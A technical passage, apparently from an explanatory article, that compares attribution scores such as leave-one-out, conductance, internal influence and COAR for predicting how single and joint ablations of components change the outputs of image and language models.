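| `LayerConductance` | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
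| `LayerIntegratedGradients` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| `InternalInfluence` | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

The output rises from 0 to 1, so the first two scores satisfy completeness and the third does not.

Shah and colleagues name the library but not the class they used. The baseline's name and the citation both suggest they used `InternalInfluence`. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* describes that method as similar to applying Integrated Gradients to the layer, which may be where their wording comes from. If they used `InternalInfluence`, their internal influence results are for a score that ignores the size and sign of the activations. If they used `LayerIntegratedGradients` instead, the score included both, and any poor predictions would need another explanation.

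## Where the four scores disagree, and why

At $x = 1$, the three-unit network gets these scores from the four methods:

| Method | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave-one-out | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| gradient-times-parameter | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| neuron conductance | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| internal influence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

Each score is a gradient, or an average of several gradients, usually multiplied by a displacement. The methods differ in where they take the gradient and in which displacement they use:

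| Method | Where it takes the gradient | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| leave-one-out | everywhere between the ablated and the intact component, with the others intact | the change that ablation makes |
| gradient-times-parameter | at the intact network | the change that ablation makes |
| neuron conductance | at inputs between the reference input and the actual one | the unit's change in activation since the reference input |
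| internal influence | at the same inputs as conductance | none |

(Leave-one-out needs no gradients in practice, but it equals the average gradient along the component's own ablation path.)

For unit 1, the displacement is 1 or makes no difference, so the scores disagree only because they take the gradient at different points. At the intact network, the cap is active and the gradient is 0. If unit 1 alone shrinks to zero, the cap is active for half of the way, so the average gradient is 0.5. If the input shrinks, unit 2 shrinks with it and the cap is active for a quarter of the way, so the average gradient is 0.75.

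For unit 3 the gradient is 0.1 everywhere. Three methods multiply it by −5 and agree. Internal influence doesn't, and gets the opposite sign.

Conductance and ablation can also use different displacements, though they don't in this network because all its activations are zero on the reference input. Suppose unit 3 computed $-4x - 1$ instead of $-5x$. Its activation at $x = 1$ would still be −5, and setting that to zero would still raise the output by 0.5. But its activation on the reference input would be −1, so the unit's conductance would be 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

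Gradient-times-parameter and conductance agree exactly in a ReLU network without biases when the output is a logit and the reference input is all zeros. In such a network, halving the input halves every activation and the output but leaves every gradient unchanged. Averaging gradients along the path therefore changes nothing, and both scores equal the gradient times the activation. Any disagreement between them must come from biases, normalisation or other constants, such as the cap of 1.5 in the small network. Leave-one-out can still differ from both, because removing a single filter can switch later ReLUs on or off.

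### Pooling scores from several layers

Ranking all components in a network also requires scores from different layers to share a scale. Leave-one-out scores do, since each is the change in the same output after the same kind of intervention. Conductance scores are also in units of the output, but by completeness, the scores in every complete layer add up to the same total, $F(x) - F(x')$, however fragile or robust the layer is.

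A network with two layers of two units shows the consequence. Let

$$a_1 = a_2 = x, \qquad s = \min(a_1 + a_2,\ 1), \qquad b_1 = b_2 = s, \qquad F = b_1 b_2.$$

At $x = 1$ the output is 1. Either first-layer unit can supply all of $s$ alone, so ablating one of them doesn't change the output. Ablating either second-layer unit makes the output zero.

| Method | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
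| leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| gradient-times-parameter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| neuron conductance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| internal influence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Conductance must sum to 1 over each layer, and the units within a layer are identical, so all four units score 0.5. Ranking them together by conductance therefore doesn't separate the harmless ablations from the fatal ones. This is an inference from the definitions, not a published finding, and how much it matters in large trained networks is an open question.

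The width of a layer also matters. Dhamdhere and colleagues scored GoogLeNet layers with between 256 and 1,024 filters. With equal totals, the average conductance per filter is four times as high in the narrowest layer as in the widest. In a ResNet, layers inside residual branches have unequal totals, but these totals still do not measure the damage from ablation, because they depend on how much of the output's change bypasses each layer.

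Internal influence scores have no common scale, because their size depends on the scale of the activations and the number of positions in a feature map. This may partly explain the method's mixed results. It did well when Leino and colleagues ranked units within a single fully connected layer of VGG16, where the problem is much smaller, but poorly when Dhamdhere and colleagues pooled filters from nine convolutional layers.

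### Agreement with single ablations

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the scores on 100 ImageNet validation images, using the 5,484 filters in the nine GoogLeNet layers. For each image, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, ablated them one at a time and recorded the drop in the predicted class's logit. They ablated a filter by setting its bias to minus infinity, which makes its output zero after the ReLU. They then did the same with the top ten filters under each of three other scores.

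They also ran a comparison on 100 inputs to their sentiment network, which has 256 filters in its convolutional layer. The Pearson correlations with the ablation scores were:

| Score | GoogLeNet | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| neuron conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient times activation replaces gradient-times-parameter here. The two are equal for a filter followed by a ReLU if the parameters include the bias and there is no normalisation between the filter and the ReLU.

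The GoogLeNet figures are not strictly comparable, because each score was tested on a different set of ten filters. Correlations over ten points are also noisy. For internal influence, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.61 across the middle half of the images.

A correlation also ignores errors of scale and offset. In the three-unit network, all four methods give units 1 and 2 the same score and unit 3 a lower one, so the correlation between any two methods is exactly 1. This includes internal influence, even though it gives unit 3 the wrong sign, and gradient-times-parameter, even though it produces zeros.

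The negative correlation in the sentiment network is hard to explain. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute it to the missing displacement, specifically to word embeddings with mostly negative values. But a negative embedding value times a negative weight raises a filter's activation, so the embeddings alone do not determine its sign. If the filters' outputs came from a ReLU, influence should have the right sign to first order, as in the VGG16 layer. Either some of the scored activations were negative, or the gradients changed sign along the path.

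### Whether single ablations favour gradients

Dhamdhere and colleagues discount the first row of the table. They think that ablating filters one by one is much like computing a discrete gradient, and that its resemblance to gradient times activation is therefore artificial.

Leave-one-out and gradient-times-parameter both leave the rest of the network intact, whereas conductance dims the whole image and changes every filter together. But the first two agree only if the network responds almost linearly to the ablation.

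Their own saturation example is a counterexample. A unit computes $y = 2x$, and the output is $\min(y, 1)$ (the original misprints the minimum as a maximum). At $x = 1$, zeroing the unit lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its leave-one-out score is 1. Its conductance is also 1, but its gradient times activation is 0. In the three-unit network, too, unit 1's leave-one-out score of 0.5 is closer to its conductance, 0.75, than to its gradient score, 0.

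Language models provide an empirical test. If single interventions resembled gradients by construction, the correlation between attribution patching and exact patching would always be high. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured it on the Mary-and-John task:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.671 | 0.961 | 0.551 |
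| GPT-2 large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.728 | 0.981 | 0.507 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.879 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.684 | 0.933 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |

Attention outputs in the smaller models behave as Dhamdhere and colleagues would predict, but most other correlations are far lower. The disagreement may also come from very few components. In Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's total error.

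Zhang and Wang averaged the gradient along each component's own path, which brought the scores closer to exact patching in all nine combinations of model and task they tried. On the Mary-and-John task in Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the error on the top five components fell from 14.8% to 3.2%. Comparison with single interventions therefore favours a method that moves one component at a time by the right amount, not the gradient at the intact network as such.

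The 0.92 correlation is therefore a finding about GoogLeNet, where removing one of the 5,484 filters usually has a nearly linear effect, at least among filters with large gradient scores. A saturated filter has a gradient near zero and never enters the gradient method's top ten, so the test excluded the method's most typical error. But this restriction can't fully explain the high correlation, because the sentiment comparison does not appear to be limited to top filters and its correlation was even higher. The sentiment network has only a pooling step and a layer of ten neurons between the filters and the output, which leaves less room for nonlinear effects.

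### Flipping predictions and choosing filters

Dhamdhere and colleagues also ablated several filters together and counted how many it took to change the predicted class. When they removed filters in order of conductance, it took 3.7 on average. Only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. When they removed the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for only 5 of the 100 images.

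The gap between 97 and 5 images is too large to be noise. One likely reason is that influence ignores the activation, so it can give a high score to a filter that the image barely activates, and removing such a filter has almost no effect. The result also limits the argument about pooled layers, since the filters ranked highest by pooled conductance clearly included some that mattered.

Dhamdhere and colleagues report no such count for gradient times activation, leave-one-out or randomly chosen filters, so the test can't show whether conductance is better than its closest alternatives at finding filters to remove together. The test also uses only the ranking, so a score can put the right filters first and still be far off about how much the output will fall.

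In their feature-selection study, described earlier, conductance had the highest average accuracy. They print separate results for two of the four groups of classes: five kinds of water vessel, and five unrelated classes (matchstick, meerkat, ruffed grouse, cheeseburger and toaster). The accuracies in per cent were:

| Classes | Filters selected | Activation | Internal influence | Gradient times activation | Conductance |
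|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water vessels | 5 | 37.8 | 45.1 | 32.9 | 48.8 |
| water vessels | 10 | 36.6 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 68.3 |
| water vessels | 15 | 47.6 | 72.0 | 64.6 | 70.7 |
| water vessels | 20 | 54.9 | 68.3 | 69.5 | 79.3 |
| unrelated | 5 | 54.8 | 50.0 | 67.9 | 88.1 |
| unrelated | 10 | 61.9 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 94.0 |
| unrelated | 15 | 65.5 | 73.8 | 85.7 | 96.4 |
| unrelated | 20 | 69.0 | 75.0 | 88.1 | 94.0 |

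Conductance leads in every row except one, where internal influence leads. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 82 and 84 images. If those sizes are right, internal influence leads that row by one image.

Conductance and gradient times activation rank in the opposite order in the ablation study. This can happen because a filter can be informative about a class without being necessary for the prediction. Units 1 and 2 of the small network each carry all the information about $x$, and a classifier trained on either would do well. Gradient-times-parameter gives both units zero because together they saturate the output, while conductance gives both 0.75. Overlooking such units does more harm when only five filters are available. Averaged over all four groups, the gap was about 12 points with five filters and 3 with twenty.

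### Comparisons on language models

In *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared exact, gradient and path-averaged scores for the edges between components. They kept the highest-scoring edges as a circuit, replaced the activations on all other edges with those from an altered prompt, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. They tested circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges.

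Their circuit-model distance is the average gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, so zero is best. They also trained a small transformer with a known circuit and measured how well each score separates its edges from the rest (the AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance). Exact patching of every edge was feasible in only a few settings:

| Edge score | Distance: GPT-2, Mary and John | Distance: Qwen-2.5, Mary and John | Distance: Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | AUROC: known circuit |
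|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact effect of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| gradient at the original prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| gradient averaged between the two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| gradient averaged between the two sets of activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The score averaged between inputs multiplies internal influence by the total change in activation, which makes it closely related to two of the baselines. In the three-unit network it gives 0.75, 0.75 and −0.5, the same as conductance. The benchmark includes no score that leaves out the change in activation altogether.

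The exact effects come first on GPT-2, but elsewhere they do much worse than the gradients they are supposed to improve on. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it takes so long, and the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. The AUROC of 0.28 may have a different cause. It is worse than chance, and reversing the ranking would raise it to 0.72, about the same as the plain gradient, so the scores may be informative but have the wrong sign.

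The benefit of averaging the gradient between inputs depends on how one builds the circuit. Circuit-model distance ranks edges by the size of their effect, whether helpful or harmful. By that measure, averaging beat the plain gradient in 4 of the 11 combinations of model and task, tied in 4 and lost in 3. The circuit performance ratio ranks edges by their signed score and is higher for circuits that perform the task well. Averaging beat the plain gradient on this measure in all 11 combinations.

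The choice of displacement can matter more than where the gradient is taken. With the plain gradient on GPT-2, the distance was 0.03 when the displacement was measured to the activation on the altered prompt, but 0.29 when it was measured to the mean activation. Averaging the gradient left the distance at 0.03. Mueller and colleagues expected the altered prompt to do better because their test replaces activations in the same way. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, averaging the gradient mattered more. It lowered the distance from 0.15 to 0.02, while switching to the mean displacement raised it only to 0.18.

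Even for single effects, two scores can rank components similarly but differ on the sizes of the effects. Zhang and Wang report rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between attribution patching and exact patching from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. Even in the Gemma-2-2B case, where the rankings agreed most, the average error on the top five components was 51.7%.

Results from the two kinds of test can diverge widely, as they do for GIM, the method with modified softmax gradients. In Zhang and Wang's tests, GIM estimated single effects worse than the plain gradient did, with an error of 54.7% on GPT-2's Mary-and-John task. Yet *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* reports state-of-the-art results for GIM on the circuit track of the MIB benchmark, which tests each circuit as a whole.

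## Testing summed scores on joint ablations

A method that ranks components well or closely matches the effects of single ablations may still fail to predict the output when many components are ablated together. Shah and colleagues directly tested predictions of these joint ablations for the four baselines and COAR.

### The protocol

For one example $z$, the test goes as follows:

1. Fix an ablation fraction, such as 10%, and draw $K$ random sets of components $A_1, \dots, A_K$ of that size, with every such set equally likely. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, each set contains about 231 of the 2,306 filters.
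2. Ablate each set, run the network on the example and record the true output $f_k = f(z, A_k)$.
3. For each set, add up the scores of the components left intact, plus the constant. This gives the estimate $\hat f_k = \hat f(z, A_k)$.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists of numbers, where $\bar f$ and $\bar{\hat f}$ are their means:

$$\rho(z) = \frac{\sum_k (f_k - \bar f)(\hat f_k - \bar{\hat f})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (f_k - \bar f)^2 \;\sum_k (\hat f_k - \bar{\hat f})^2}}$$

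Repeating this for many test examples and averaging $\rho(z)$ gives one figure per method.

The correlation is computed across the ablated sets of a single image, which makes the test harder than correlating across images. Some images have a large margin and others a small one regardless of which filters are ablated, so a method could get a good correlation across images just by separating the easy ones from the hard ones. Within one image, it has to predict which random tenths of the filters do more damage when ablated.

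### All eight sets of the small network

The three-unit network has only eight possible sets, so we can run all of them. With a constant of zero, the estimates are:

| Ablated units | True output | Leave-one-out | Gradient-times-parameter | Conductance | Internal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
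| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.96** | **0.42** | **0.98** | **0.84** |

For leave-one-out, the true outputs have a mean of 0.625 and the estimates a mean of 0.25. The products of the deviations sum to 2.0, and the squared deviations sum to 2.875 and 1.5, so the correlation is 2.0 / √(2.875 × 1.5) = 0.96.

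Gradient-times-parameter does worst because it gives units 1 and 2 a score of zero. Its estimate therefore depends only on whether unit 3 is intact, while the true output depends mostly on units 1 and 2. Internal influence gives unit 3 the wrong sign, but this lowers the correlation less because unit 3 has a smaller effect on the output.

This ranking may not hold in a real network, and it changes even in the toy network if we ablate each unit with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5. Leave-one-out then scores 0.99, conductance 0.98, internal influence 0.78 and gradient-times-parameter 0.53. Leave-one-out comes first because unit 2 is usually intact when unit 1 is ablated, which is the situation it measures. The toy network also favors conductance, because nothing bypasses its single layer and zero ablation happens to use the same displacement as conductance.

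The example also departs from the protocol by mixing sets of different sizes. With sets of a single size, it could not distinguish the methods, because their scores for the three units are perfectly correlated and every method would get a correlation of exactly 1.

### Errors that correlation misses

Correlation ignores errors of scale and offset, so a method can have a correlation near 1 while its predicted margins are all far off. Fixing the ablation fraction hides another kind of error. Every set then leaves the same number of components intact, so adding a constant to every score shifts all the estimates equally, and the test can detect only errors in the differences between scores.

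A stricter measure is $R^2$, which compares the squared errors with those of a predictor that always guesses the mean output:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (f_k - \hat f_k)^2}{\sum_k (f_k - \bar f)^2}$$

$R^2$ is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than the mean, and negative for worse ones. *SPEX* (2025) uses it to evaluate explanations of language models on 10,000 random masks of each input. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP, a popular way of scoring input features, can have an $R^2$ below zero on such masks.

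In the small network, the results are considerably different when measured by $R^2$. The middle column below uses a constant of zero, as Shah and colleagues do for the baselines. The last column uses the constant that makes the estimate correct for the intact network, and finding it takes only one extra run.

| Method | Correlation | $R^2$, constant zero | $R^2$, constant matched to the intact output |
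|---|---|---|---|
| leave-one-out | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| gradient-times-parameter | 0.42 | −1.96 | −0.91 |
| neuron conductance | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| internal influence | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

With a constant of zero, internal influence beats leave-one-out, but only because leave-one-out's estimates are too low by a fixed 0.5 on six of the eight sets. Matching the constant removes that error and puts leave-one-out ahead. Correlation doesn't depend on this arbitrary choice of constant, which is a good reason to use it when comparing methods. Someone who wants to predict the margin itself also needs $R^2$ or the average error.

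### How COAR fits its scores

COAR treats joint ablation as a source of training data. It draws $m$ random sets at a chosen ablation fraction, runs the ablated network on the example for each one, and then finds the scores and the constant that minimise the squared error of the linear estimate:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(b + \sum_{i \notin A_k} w_i - f(z, A_k)\Big)^2$$

This is ordinary linear regression with a binary variable for whether each component is intact. Each example needs its own regression. COAR needs no gradients and never has to ablate a component alone.

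If we ablate each component independently of the others and have enough data, a component's fitted score is the average output with it intact minus the average output with it ablated, while the other components vary at random. Over the eight sets of the small network, the output averages 1.0 with unit 1 intact and 0.25 with it ablated, so its score is 0.75. Unit 2 gets the same score, and unit 3 gets 0.375 − 0.875 = −0.5. With these scores and the fitted constant of 0.125, all eight estimates are off by exactly 0.125.

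Conductance gives these same scores, because both methods split the capped total of 1.5 evenly between two identical units. The correlation of 0.98 is the highest that any additive scores can reach on these eight sets.

The fitted scores depend on the ablation fraction. Removing unit 1 lowers the output by 0.5 if unit 2 is intact and by 1.0 if unit 2 is also removed. With an ablation probability of $p$, the average drop is $0.5 + 0.5p$, which is 0.55 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.75 at $p = 0.5$. As $p$ approaches zero, the COAR score approaches the leave-one-out score. Shah and colleagues found a similar dependence in the ImageNet ResNet-50, where they fitted one set of scores at 5% and another at 10%. The 5% scores predicted the effects of small ablations better, and the 10% scores predicted the effects of large ones better.

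Shah and colleagues chose what fraction of components to ablate by checking how much the ablations damaged each network. If too many components are ablated at once, the network may stop working, and its outputs are then of little use for understanding the original. Ablating 15% of the components caused a significant drop in accuracy for the ResNets but not for the Vision Transformer. They settled on 10% for the CIFAR-10 network and 5% for the two ImageNet networks.

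The training sets all have exactly the same size, so one can add the same amount to every score, lower the constant to compensate, and fit the data equally well. The data therefore don't determine the constant or the general level of the scores, and the solver has to select one of the equally good fits, for example by favoring small scores. This choice doesn't affect the correlation at any fixed ablation fraction, but it could affect the sign of a score close to zero.

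### Results on three image classifiers

The average correlations were as follows. In each network, the lowest fraction is the one at which Shah and colleagues fitted COAR.

| Network | Ablation fraction | Internal influence | Conductance | Gradient-times-parameter | Leave-one-out | COAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| | 12.5% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
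| | 15% | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| | 7.5% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| | 10% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 5% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| | 7.5% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| | 10% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

COAR comes first in every row, followed by leave-one-out and then gradient-times-parameter. Conductance and internal influence predict almost nothing, and in the ResNet-50 their estimates are essentially unrelated to the true outputs. In the small network, by contrast, conductance did best and gradient-times-parameter did worst.

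The squared correlation is the share of the variation that the estimates would explain after the best possible rescaling. At the lowest fractions, this is roughly 27% for leave-one-out and 56% for COAR in the ResNet-18, 12% and 42% in the ResNet-50, and 42% and 58% in the Vision Transformer. COAR's scores are the best additive scores in the comparison and were fitted to predict the effects of joint ablations, but they still leave about half of the variation unexplained.

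At higher ablation fractions, COAR's correlation in the ResNet-18 declines gracefully, from 0.75 to 0.68. Shah and colleagues describe the decline as graceful for every method, but leave-one-out loses most of its predictive power in the ResNet-50, where its correlation falls from 0.34 to 0.10 when the fraction doubles.

Gradient-times-parameter reaches 83% of leave-one-out's correlation in the Vision Transformer at 5%, but only about half in the two ResNets. In the Vision Transformer, it achieves a correlation of 0.54 with about as much computation as three forward passes, while leave-one-out needs 82,945 passes to reach 0.65.

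The exact single effects did better than their gradient approximation in all nine rows. In the MIB benchmark, the approximation did better in both Qwen-2.5 settings, but the scores were used only to decide which edges to keep. Shah and colleagues score each image separately and use both the size and the order of the scores.

Averages could hide large differences between images, so they also plotted ten randomly picked images, five from each dataset, for the two ResNets. The ranges of the correlations were:

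| Method | Five CIFAR-10 images | Five ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| COAR | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.66 to 0.77 |
| leave-one-out | 0.56 to 0.71 | 0.28 to 0.61 |
| gradient-times-parameter | 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| neuron conductance | −0.06 to 0.29 | −0.06 to 0.08 |
| internal influence | 0.00 to 0.15 | −0.02 to 0.04 |

On all ten images, COAR came first, leave-one-out second and gradient-times-parameter third. Conductance beat internal influence on five images and lost on the other five, so its small lead in the averages comes from occasional images such as the one with 0.29. Leave-one-out varies far more between ImageNet images than COAR does. On all five ImageNet images, gradient-times-parameter has a higher correlation than its average of 0.17 at a 5% ablation fraction. This may be luck, or the plots may use a smaller fraction than the main results.

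### Is the comparison fair?

COAR has an advantage because Shah and colleagues fit it to the same kind of data that they test it on, while none of the baselines uses joint ablations. The sets in the test are new, but they come from the same distribution as the training sets. Testing at other fractions only partly reduces this advantage, since 7.5% and 10% are close to 5%.

The advantage does not invalidate the result, because learning from joint ablations is a legitimate way to predict them. But the table compares a method built for this task with four that were not, and its main lesson is that anyone who adds up leave-one-out or gradient scores to predict a large ablation should expect errors of this size.

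The range of fractions tested also favours COAR. Leave-one-out is exact by definition when only one component is ablated, with a correlation of 1, so it must beat COAR below some small fraction. Nobody seems to have measured that fraction. The published comparison starts at 5%, or about 1,136 filters in the ResNet-50, but many practical uses involve far fewer. For example, Shah and colleagues ablated three filters to correct the ResNet-50's classification of a picture of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard. Leave-one-out could well be the better predictor for an edit of that size.

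COAR also had a larger budget. The following table counts ablated runs per example for COAR, and all forward passes for leave-one-out:

| Network | Leave-one-out | COAR, main results | Ratio | Smallest COAR run shown to beat leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,307 | 50,000 | 22 | 5,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,721 | 100,000 | 4.4 | 20,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,945 | 200,000 | 2.4 | none tested |

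The last column largely answers this objection. In the ResNet-50, COAR still had a higher correlation than leave-one-out with 20,000 runs, which is fewer than leave-one-out itself needs. In the ResNet-18 it won with 5,000 runs, about twice as many as leave-one-out. Cutting the ResNet-18 sample from 50,000 to 10,000 lowered COAR's correlation only from 0.7 to 0.65. (Shah and colleagues quote 0.7 for the full sample here, slightly below the 0.75 in their main results.)

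The ResNet-50 result is surprising because 20,000 runs give fewer equations than there are scores to fit. Infinitely many sets of scores therefore fit the training data exactly, and the quality of the estimate depends on which set the solver returns. Shah and colleagues used a solver called fast-l1, whose name suggests that it penalizes the absolute size of the scores, which sets many of them to zero. Such a penalty works well if most filters have little effect on the model's output for a given image.

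Joint ablations can use fewer runs partly because each run carries information about every component. A leave-one-out run tests only one of the 22,720 filters, while a run that ablates 5% of them tests them all at once. The effect of any one filter is then mixed with those of over a thousand others, and the regression separates them by comparing many runs.

A count of forward passes leaves out the work of fitting COAR, which solves a separate regression for every image, with up to 82,944 scores in each. Shah and colleagues run these regressions in parallel on graphics processors. After its forward passes, leave-one-out needs only a subtraction. Gradient-times-parameter and conductance predict worse, but they use a small fraction of the compute of either method.

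### Networks tested with COAR alone

Shah and colleagues also applied COAR to two language models, without any of the baselines. In GPT-2, the components were 64,512 weight vectors, and the output function was the correct-class margin averaged over all the tokens of a short children's story. They fitted COAR to 200,000 ablations for each of 1,000 stories. In Phi-2, a larger model, they grouped the weight vectors into 55,552 blocks of ten. The task was to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage of text, with 100,000 ablations for each of 500 questions. They fitted both models at an ablation fraction of 2.5%:

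| Ablation fraction | GPT-2, stories | Phi-2, yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 2.5% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Leave-one-out would have taken about a third as many runs as COAR in GPT-2 and a little over half as many in Phi-2, so compute can't have been the reason for omitting it. Without that comparison, the figures don't show that COAR is better than the baselines in language models. An output averaged over many tokens may also be easier to predict than the margin on one photograph, because some of the irregular effects on single tokens would cancel out. If so, leave-one-out might do well too.

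The same is true of their tests on other image networks. On CIFAR-10, COAR had a correlation of 0.65 in a small Vision Transformer and 0.85 in a fully connected network with one hidden layer. The second result came from ablating half of the network's 3,072 neurons at a time. The difference supports the idea that additive scores work better in shallow networks, where components can affect one another through fewer later layers, but the two networks also differ in many other ways.

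### A group test on handwritten digits

Before COAR, Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether summed scores predict the effect of removing a group of neurons, using a small convolutional network for MNIST handwritten digits. They scored one layer at a time. In each layer, they ablated the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from those on a black reference image, by resetting them to their reference activations. The output function was the highest logit minus the average of all the logits. They compared the change in this output with the sum of the ablated neurons' scores.

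This design suits conductance because resetting a neuron to its reference activation uses the same displacement as the score, and working within one layer avoids comparing scores across layers. By completeness, the summed scores would exactly predict the effect of resetting the whole layer. The test measures how far their predictions are off when only part of the layer is reset. In the small network, conductance correctly predicts that resetting units 1 and 2 together lowers the output by 1.5, but it predicts a drop of 0.75 for unit 1 alone, when the true drop is 0.5.

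Shrikumar and colleagues compared conductance with the gradient at the actual input times the neuron's difference from its reference activation. They also included DeepLIFT, an older method that distributes the output's difference from its reference value backwards through the layers by fixed rules. It needs no integration. The mean absolute errors were:

| Score | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer |
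|---|---|---|
| neuron conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| neuron conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| gradient times difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Conductance, which averages the gradient along the path, did slightly worse than the single gradient in both layers, by less than half a per cent. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this, because a single gradient is vulnerable to saturation. A close match would be expected if this network's biases are small.

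The default version of DeepLIFT did better, with an error 43% below that of conductance in the second layer. It uses a different rule, RevealCancel, in the fully connected layers after the convolutions. RevealCancel was designed for cases where both Integrated Gradients and the simpler Rescale rule fail. The improvement shows that two scores can both satisfy completeness and one can still predict a partial ablation much better than the other.

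Differences between logits are usually in the tens at most, so errors in the hundreds are strangely large, and the table is more useful as a ranking than as a measure of error size. The test can't confirm or contradict the low correlations for conductance in the ResNets, because it has no leave-one-out scores and uses one deliberately chosen set per image instead of many random ones. But conductance and the gradient do equally well when the ablation matches conductance's displacement and stays within one layer of a plain network, which suggests that conductance is not simply a poor version of the gradient.

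### Related tests since 2024

No one appears to have independently repeated the four-way comparison in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which fits a regression to random joint ablations of attention heads in Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The regression predicts accuracy on a whole task, such as 100 school mathematics problems, so each head gets one score per task instead of one per example.

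They assume that only a few heads matter for a task and that the effects of removing those heads roughly add up, and they treat interactions as noise. The regression is a Lasso, which penalizes the absolute values of the scores and so sets most of them to zero. Under these assumptions, according to compressed sensing theory, the number of ablated runs needed grows as $k \log(N/k)$ for $k$ important heads out of $N$. For 5 heads out of 1,000, this is about 26 times an unknown constant, whereas leave-one-out takes 1,000 ablated runs. They also found that the regression was more stable if every head appeared in about the same number of ablated sets.

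Leave-one-out does better in Bair and colleagues' comparison than in that of Shah and colleagues. Ablating heads one at a time and selecting those whose removal did the most damage found the important heads, and the regression reached comparable accuracy with up to 50 times fewer evaluations. The two findings are compatible because the tests differ. Finding five heads whose removal ruins a model's arithmetic only requires giving the right heads the largest scores, whereas predicting the margin after removing a random 5% of all components also depends on thousands of small scores, whose errors add up.

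Regression on random ablations also has a limit that more data cannot remove. Butler and colleagues masked random words, sentences and image patches in the inputs to language and vision models and fitted a Lasso to the outputs. As they added more masks, the Lasso's $R^2$ levelled off, while a model that included interactions kept improving. Their method could also prune more attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than the Lasso could. The first experiment masked inputs, so we cannot use the level at which $R^2$ flattened to predict the level for filters. But COAR's estimate is linear in the same way, so at some point extra runs will stop improving it too.

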